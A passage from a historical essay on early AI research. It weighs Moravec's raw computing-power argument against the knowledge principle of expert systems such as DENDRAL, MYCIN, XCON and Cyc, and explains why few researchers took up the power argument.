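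They used "power" more broadly than Moravec, to include clever algorithms as well as fast machines. They also admitted that the contrast was a caricature, because a person uses existing knowledge and procedures to organise new ones.

One of Minsky and Papert's examples is a mathematician who has to find the volume of an odd shape. He might cut it into familiar shapes, or enclose it in one and subtract the excess. The advice to try these methods does not appear in the finished proof, so a program that has only the axioms lacks what the mathematician used to find the proof. Another example is the fable in which a fox praises a crow's voice so that it will sing and drop its meat. A program that takes the praise literally will misunderstand the story, and simpler grammar or faster deduction will not help. It needs knowledge of flattery, which requires some idea of purpose. Minsky and Papert thought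 that fewer than a million statements would be enough for a powerful intelligence to operate in the real world.

They applied the same idea to vision, where Moravec's case was strongest. Arnold Griffith, a student in their laboratory, had a program that searched a picture for the edges of objects. Its quick first pass often missed real lines but rarely reported false ones. A later stage checked whether the lines enclosed regions of a reasonable shape, and ran slow, careful tests only where a line seemed to be missing. This made the program much more reliable for the same amount of computing. But the scenes had to consist of simple objects with few shadows or reflections, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary sight.

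In 1977, Goldstein and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* described the move from power to knowledge as a change of paradigm that had already happened. They wanted somewhat faster machines with more memory, especially for vision and speech, but wrote that the fundamental difficulties were "not limitations due to hardware". The problem was how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could still use individual facts effectively.

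One example used to argue for the importance of knowledge was the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather." Most people take the feather to be what John used. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose", they take the nose to be part of the girl, although the grammar is the same. A five-year-old understands both sentences correctly from knowing about feathers and noses.

Goldstein and Papert also argued from child development. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, they held that a young child already has the necessary biological hardware, so a child becomes more intelligent by acquiring knowledge. This reasonably explains the difference between a child and an adult, but it has no bearing on whether a PDP-10 has enough hardware, because by Moravec's estimate the child starts with about a million times as much.

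### What the expert systems achieved

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had the most impressive evidence for the importance of knowledge. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), he summed up the group's experience as "in the knowledge is the power". He pointed out that human experts are specialists. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra, so his skill at chess probably doesn't come from a powerful general method of thinking.

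The group had begun DENDRAL in 1965. It takes a molecule's chemical formula and measurements from laboratory instruments, and proposes ways in which the atoms could fit together. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, showed what each kind of knowledge contributed for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N:

| Knowledge used so far | Structures left | Reduction at this step |
|---|---|---|
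| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| + how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| + rules for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 11 times |
| + basic chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| + rules for reading the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum | 1 | 1.1 million times |

They wrote that someone who preferred to rely on computing speed could wait until perhaps 1995 for a machine with 43 million processors. The alternative, available in 1965, was to ask the chemists who routinely solved such problems.

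The table slightly overstates the contribution of knowledge. All the steps before the last reduce the number of structures only 40-fold. The final factor of a million comes from rules for reading an NMR spectrum, which are useless without the spectrum, so some of the reduction is due to data from a second instrument. A computer checking a thousand candidates a second would get through all 43 million in 12 hours, although it would still need chemical knowledge to tell which one fitted the measurements. The growth in the number of possible structures matters more for larger molecules. The alkanes, which contain only carbon and hydrogen and have no rings or double bonds, have 366,319 possible structures with 20 carbon atoms and about 4.1 billion with 30.

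MYCIN, another Stanford program, advised doctors on treating serious infections. It used about 500 rules and worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and asking the doctor for any missing facts. In a study by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had prescribed them. The specialists rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN beat the best of the five by only two ratings out of 80, so the safest reading is that it was about as good as a specialist at this task. Doctors never adopted it for routine use.

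PUFF diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its builders took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and spent less than 50 hours with a lung expert. They extracted 55 rules from 100 selected cases in less than ten person-weeks of their own time. Feigenbaum reported that on 150 new cases PUFF agreed with the expert about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. This measures how well PUFF imitated the expert, not how often either was right. But PUFF supports the claim about knowledge well, because the same reasoning program became competent in a different branch of medicine when its builders gave it different rules.

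The greatest commercial success was R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) renamed XCON. A customer's order for a VAX computer typically involved about 90 components, and someone had to check that they would work together, add whatever was missing and draw a plan of where everything went. Three earlier attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that XCON configured more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX-11 machines, faster than people had and with fewer mistakes. That figure does not measure how many orders it configured correctly.

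MYCIN ran on a PDP-10, which by Moravec's estimate had about a millionth of the brain's computing power, yet in its narrow field it did about as well as a medical specialist. Specialist judgement therefore does not require computing power anywhere near the brain's, at least when people make the observations and type them in, as doctors did for MYCIN.

### The knowledge principle

In 1987 Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko, stated the general lesson as the knowledge principle, that a program performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". In many practical tasks, a program needed 50 to 1,000 rules to reach the level of an ordinary practitioner, and about as many again to get most of the way to the level of the best experts. Rules added after that covered only rare cases.

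Lenat and Feigenbaum also gave the most careful argument against relying on speed. Faster or more parallel hardware divides search time by a constant, whereas knowledge can reduce the exponent. For hard technical tasks, they doubted that even the constant would be large, because the parts of the work depend on one another. A million people working together could not cure cancer in a fifth of a second, since each experiment takes months and its results determine which experiments are worth doing next.

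But they made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard of success. Ten years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, they conceded that a large enough constant could be enough to beat every human at chess or to understand speech as fast as people talk. They also listed perception and movement among the areas where the knowledge principle might not apply, or might even do harm. Moravec had estimated that machines were a million times too slow for those abilities, so the two sides disagreed less about vision than their slogans suggest.

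The case for knowledge had one piece of direct evidence that computing power was not the bottleneck, which came from Lenat's learning program Eurisko. It had run for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen subjects. Lenat had expected processor time to be what finally limited it, but he decided that it lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. On a 1 MIPS machine, 3,000 hours comes to about 10¹³ instructions, which is as much computing as a brain does in about half a minute by Moravec's lowest estimate. Eurisko may have stalled for lack of knowledge, but its stalling after so little computation can hardly rule out a lack of computing power.

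### Where the explosion argument fails

The formula log s / log b, which gives the extra plies gained from a speed-up of s at branching factor b, assumes that b falls only when a person supplies the knowledge to reduce it. A fast machine can also reduce b without that help, as modern chess engines do by running shallow preliminary searches. At an effective branching factor of 2, a millionfold speed-up adds 20 plies instead of four.

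In Go, which offers about 250 moves per turn, a millionfold speed-up adds only two and a half plies to a search without pruning. DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its neural networks had learned which moves were worth considering and who was winning from human games and from millions of games AlphaGo played against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from its own games and was stronger. In both programs, computing power produced the knowledge that reduced the exponent, so choosing a smaller exponent over a constant factor did not mean choosing knowledge over speed.

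Some tasks involve no combinatorial explosion. Filtering a picture takes a fixed number of operations for each point, so a machine a million times as fast can handle a million times as many points or apply a million times as many filters. Moravec's estimate for vision covered only this kind of work. Finding the right filters, however, may well involve a huge search.

Advocates of knowledge also made a prediction about chess that soon failed. In his review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy wrote that master-level play would take more than improvements to existing methods of tree search. He expected programs to need to recognise patterns and "chess ideas". But the chess machine Belle became a master in 1983 by searching eight plies with special circuits.

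### When knowledge ran short of power

Expert systems were sometimes too slow to use. DEC's engineers found the original Lisp version of XCON's rule language too slow for daily work and rewrote it in a more efficient language. The oil-services company Schlumberger had to rebuild its Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from boreholes, because the first version was so slow and unwieldy. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that a system that slows an expert down "has only negative value".

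A more serious limit was on the kind of knowledge a program could use. MYCIN had rules that linked symptoms to diseases, but no model of how a disease causes its symptoms. Other programs reasoned from underlying principles. SOPHIE, for example, could work out how a device should behave and use the same knowledge to guess which part had broken. Such programs had to take a great many small steps, and Bobrow and colleagues judged them usually too slow for large practical problems on the computers of 1986. Developers used shallow rules like MYCIN's partly because computing power was limited.

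Shallow rules made programs brittle. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines an old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. In another example, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. A person sees at once that the machine can still cut large parts but that small ones may fall through. A typical expert system for scheduling the factory could not work this out, because its builders had described the machine only in the terms that scheduling normally requires.

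### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

XCON's hand-written knowledge base took a lot of work to expand. It grew from about 750 rules in the 1980 prototype to about 3,500 by 1986, and the work took more than 50 person-years. That is at most 55 new rules per person-year, while PUFF's builders had written 55 in less than ten weeks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because XCON's team also revised many old rules and did other development work in those 50 person-years.

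About half of the added rules corrected or refined what XCON already did. Another 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and the rest extended its job to tasks such as laying out cables. The work therefore could not end while DEC kept changing its products. A new rule could also force the team to redesign older rules that interacted with it. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and with 3,500 there are 6.1 million. Someone has to find the few that actually interact. Bobrow and colleagues reported that maintenance was still expensive, though well worth it to DEC.

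### Cyc

Lenat thought the cure for brittleness was more knowledge of a different kind, the common sense that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write this common sense down. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer had taken for granted. For example, a writer who says that a factory burns coke to turn ore into metal assumes readers know that the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore.

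Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that this would take fewer than a million frames, which are structured records that each describe one concept. They had three rough estimates of the size, and two are easy to reproduce:

30,000 encyclopedia articles × 30 frames each = 900,000

200,000 hours from birth to age 21 × 4 new memories an hour = 800,000

They estimated that the plan would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Each person would have to write some 5,000 frames a year, about 90 times the rate at which DEC had added rules to XCON. A frame about water may be much easier to write than a rule for fitting circuit boards into a cabinet, but the plan left little time for testing how each new frame affected the others.

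After that, they expected Cyc to learn mainly by reading and eventually by making its own discoveries. They thought the writing and the reading might take a decade each and produce a system with knowledge as broad and deep as a person's.

By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million facts and rules, most of them written by hand, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work, at least five times the estimate. The first stage had lasted more than three times as long as planned. Cyc's size is hard to compare with the plan, which counted frames, because each frame holds several facts. Turing preferred a child machine because his sixty programmers would have needed 3,000 person-years.

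Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program could learn little unless it already knew a lot, so people would have to write a large store of knowledge before it could learn effectively from text. They dismissed several hopes as wishful thinking, including "If only our neural net were big enough." Large language models, which are very big neural networks, learned from text without any hand-written store of knowledge. They can usually tell from context whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for animals, which was one of Lenat and Feigenbaum's examples of why a program needs common sense.

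## Who read the raw power argument, and why few took it up

Few AI researchers would have come across the raw power argument in the journals they read. Moravec first wrote it up in 1974. His 1976 essay was a Stanford laboratory document with sections called "Harangue" and "Bombast". He thanked 17 people in it, including McCarthy and the vision researcher Tom Binford, so the people around him probably knew the argument. He published a version for a wider public in 1979 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine that also prints science articles. At least one computer designer, Hillis, knew the argument and recommended it in his thesis.

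Solomonoff published his equations in a five-page article in *Human Systems Management*, a management journal. In the abstract, he promises milestones, dates and advice on using rapid technological growth, but mentions neither equations nor the price of computing. Sandberg, Chalmers and Hall discussed the article, but only between 2009 and 2013.

Obscure publication only partly explains why few took up the argument, because Moravec and Solomonoff both knew leaders of the field personally. McCarthy supervised Moravec, and Minsky was a close friend of Solomonoff's. Moravec also did not campaign for his view. When Hanson complained in 1998 that one of Moravec's papers did not answer obvious objections, Moravec replied that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them".

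### Moravec's own explanation

Moravec ended his 1976 essay by asking why so few people shared a view he found obvious. In the early days of AI, he wrote, many had suspected that their machines were much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, and the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". Moravec thought researchers had stopped mentioning the problem partly out of wishful thinking, partly because they felt they could do nothing about it, and partly because admitting it might make AI look impractical and cost it funding. He also accused influential researchers of "scientific snobbery", saying they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and looked down on anyone who treated it as engineering.

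The Dartmouth proposal partly supports his history, since it allowed that existing machines might be too small.

The feeling that nothing could be done was reasonable. Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years, more than any AI laboratory could have paid. His price forecast also gave researchers little reason to act, because anyone who believed industry would sell human-equivalent hardware for a million dollars by 1986 could keep writing programs and wait.

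Fear of losing funding is harder to check, because people who keep quiet to protect their grants leave no record of it. It may explain some of the silence in the mid-1970s, soon after Lighthill's report. It doesn't fit the 1980s, when DARPA openly made the need for much faster computers part of its case for Strategic Computing. Even in 1977, Goldstein and Papert felt free to ask for faster machines.

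McCarthy's own writings are the best independent evidence of a preference for theory. In January 1987 he wrote that human-level programs might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years, because AI had conceptual problems that nobody had formulated. He compared the wait to the hundred years between Mendel's experiments and the discovery of the genetic code. In *Basic Questions*, written decades after Moravec's essay, he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough and that people had not known how to program them.

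But much of the field did not share this taste. The builders of expert systems improved their programs one rule at a time, which is the kind of engineering Moravec said AI needed. Yet they also considered knowledge more important than computing power.

Moravec also left out the possibility that his opponents had good reasons. By 1976 they could point to DENDRAL and MYCIN, which did specialists' work on ordinary computers, while he had no comparable program. An outsider would have had to weigh his calculations against the judgement of nearly everyone who had built a working system. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions partly drafted with AI, calls this hard to believe "even with the math on your side".

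### One MIPS for thirty years

By 1998 Moravec had a less personal explanation for why AI had so little computing power. He told Hanson that the major reason was money and that the attitude of McCarthy and others was a minor one. Even if researchers had pooled the "few millions" spent on AI over several decades, he said, they could not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone kept one running.

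That sum is far too low, since Strategic Computing alone cost around $1 billion, though much of this went on things other than AI. It is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's statement in his book of the same year that generous defence funding gave AI researchers of the mid-1960s access to machines costing $10 million. His claim that later supercomputers were scarce is better supported. Most of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and even the national weather service had to use something cheaper.

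Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, gave two causes for the long plateau at about 1 MIPS: falling budgets and a growing number of machines. The second cause deserves more attention, because it means that researchers were getting more computing but in smaller pieces. Moravec estimated in 1976 that time sharing left each user with about a tenth of a KA-10. Suppose that ten people shared the machine, and compare them with people who each had a workstation ten years later:

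| | Shared KA-10, mid-1970s | Own workstation, mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the machine | 0.4 MIPS | 1 MIPS |
| Speed per person | 0.04 MIPS | 1 MIPS |
| Price per person, new | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Each person had 25 times as much computing for a fifth of the price. But someone who ran a program overnight on a KA-10 with no other users already had 0.4 MIPS, so the most demanding program a researcher could run had only two or three times as much computing as before.

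Time sharing suited most AI work, because people who write and test small programs all day need a quick response more than a very fast machine. According to Moravec, the PDP-10 became the field's standard computer partly because its designers had planned for time sharing and unusual programming languages. Time sharing served Moravec's own research badly, but it suited the kind of research done by McCarthy, who had pressed MIT to adopt it when he worked there.

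The field could have pooled its money in a few laboratories. Moravec calculated in 1998 that giving all the field's equipment to 1 per cent of its sites would make each of them a hundred times as powerful, which he considered a lead of about seven years. At the slower rate of progress he gave for the 1970s, the lead would have been about 13 years. But he expected the political fallout to cost AI 90 per cent of its funding.

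The plateau also affected what researchers could learn about computing power. In his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain, Moravec wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results come from programs carefully written by hand. At about 10 MIPS, in the late 1980s, good programs for reading printed text began to appear, but they still relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed similarly. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words from any English speaker. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech and ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

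If this is right, researchers who concluded in the 1970s that hand-written knowledge worked best were correct about the machines they had. They could not see that the balance would shift towards learning on machines a hundred times as fast. This explains the neglect of the raw power argument better than snobbery does.

Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. These researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec's examples did not show that faster machines would help with those problems. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated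 knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge, Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases.

### How AI researchers received computer chess

Chess programmers did have fast machines. Moravec told Hanson that the Control Data and Cray supercomputers used for chess were often being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. But the programmers' success did little for their standing in AI. In the preface to *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, Thompson (1990) called the relationship between chess and AI "sometimes tenuous". The book includes "Perspectives on Falling from Grace", a chapter by Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, a programmer of the Soviet champion Kaissa.

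Marsland wrote in 1991 that "even today" the AI community did not readily accept that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge, but in the 1990 book he had placed this reluctance in the past. Both texts grew out of an encyclopedia article he published in 1987, so "even today" may be left over from that article. He also thought chess had forced AI researchers to accept brute force as an essential part of intelligent systems, after some initial reluctance. He added that some people still found it a mystery why such mechanical methods had worked when almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed.

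Marsland and his colleagues wrote as chess programmers who wanted more recognition, and they were unsure how far speed would take them. At a conference in 1984, a panel discussed when a computer would be the unassailed expert at chess. Newborn said five years, and Hyatt and Tony Scherzer said around the end of the century. Thompson thought it was inevitable but gave no date. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

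McCarthy objected to the purpose of the work. He wanted AI researchers to use chess the way geneticists had used the fruit fly *Drosophila* to learn about heredity, as a convenient subject for experiments. Instead, he said, chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. A faster machine that won more games did not help him understand how people manage with so little search.

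This complaint is reasonable, but it also meant that progress in chess was unlikely to change anyone's mind about computing power. In their foreword to the 1990 book, Marsland and Schaeffer proposed Go as AI's next test problem, because search did not seem to work well there and a program would need more knowledge. Thompson hoped that Go would succeed in this role "where chess has failed". Once programs had won at a game through speed, people stopped treating it as a good test of intelligence and looked for a game where speed seemed less useful.

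### Solomonoff's standing in the field

Solomonoff was unfashionable for a different reason. He had argued since the Dartmouth workshop that thinking machines should work with probabilities, while most of his colleagues preferred logic. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, writes that logical programs had immediate applications and suited the way people programmed computers, so the field largely ignored probabilistic ones. He had government funding only for a few years around 1960. When he lectured at local universities, students sometimes fell asleep or left through a side door.

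Her account is affectionate, but others described the same hostility to probability. At the American AI association's 1984 conference in Austin, a panel discussed how programs should represent uncertainty. According to the programme of a workshop held in 1985, every panellist except Judea Pearl agreed that probability was misguided or inadequate. The workshop's organisers wrote that their outrage had led them to hold it. Solomonoff, who published his equations that year, presented a paper there and called the event a "guerrilla workshop".

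Solomonoff was personally well connected and could get a hearing from Minsky, one of the most influential people in AI. They had been friends since 1952, and Solomonoff often visited MIT's AI laboratory and met Shannon regularly. Minsky wrote in 2010 that Solomonoff's early ideas about induction had "completely replaced" his own approach, which used neural networks.

The dispute over probability hurt his theory of induction much more than his forecast, whose equations contain no probabilities. At most, it reduced his authority when he wrote about the future. He would also have been a poor advocate for Moravec's argument, because he told readers that the most critical bottleneck was the lack of a theory.

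### Spending on hardware without accepting the argument

McCarthy knew the raw power argument but rejected its diagnosis. He sent detailed comments on Moravec's essay within weeks. In *Basic Questions* he also mentioned that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas, before giving his own opinion.

In the 1980s, the Japanese and American governments paid for much more powerful hardware, but mainly to run the kinds of program that people already knew how to write. Few people accepted the claim that power came first and that good programs would follow fairly easily.

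Several AI laboratories did receive parallel machines, Connection Machine CM-2s with 4,096 processors each, but Moravec told Hanson that they hardly used them. He had tried one himself in 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines. His program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map, which meant repeatedly lining up two grids of data, and the processors spent too long exchanging messages. He rewrote the program in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine. His desktop workstation provided 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done the same job with much less trouble.

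Moravec ended his 1976 essay by urging AI researchers to demand more computing power, as physicists, aeronautical engineers and meteorologists had done. But meteorologists already had equations for the atmosphere and knew that a faster computer could solve them on a finer grid. AI had nothing similar outside a few areas such as chess. Moravec did not know what the missing programs would look like either. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop such abilities from data.
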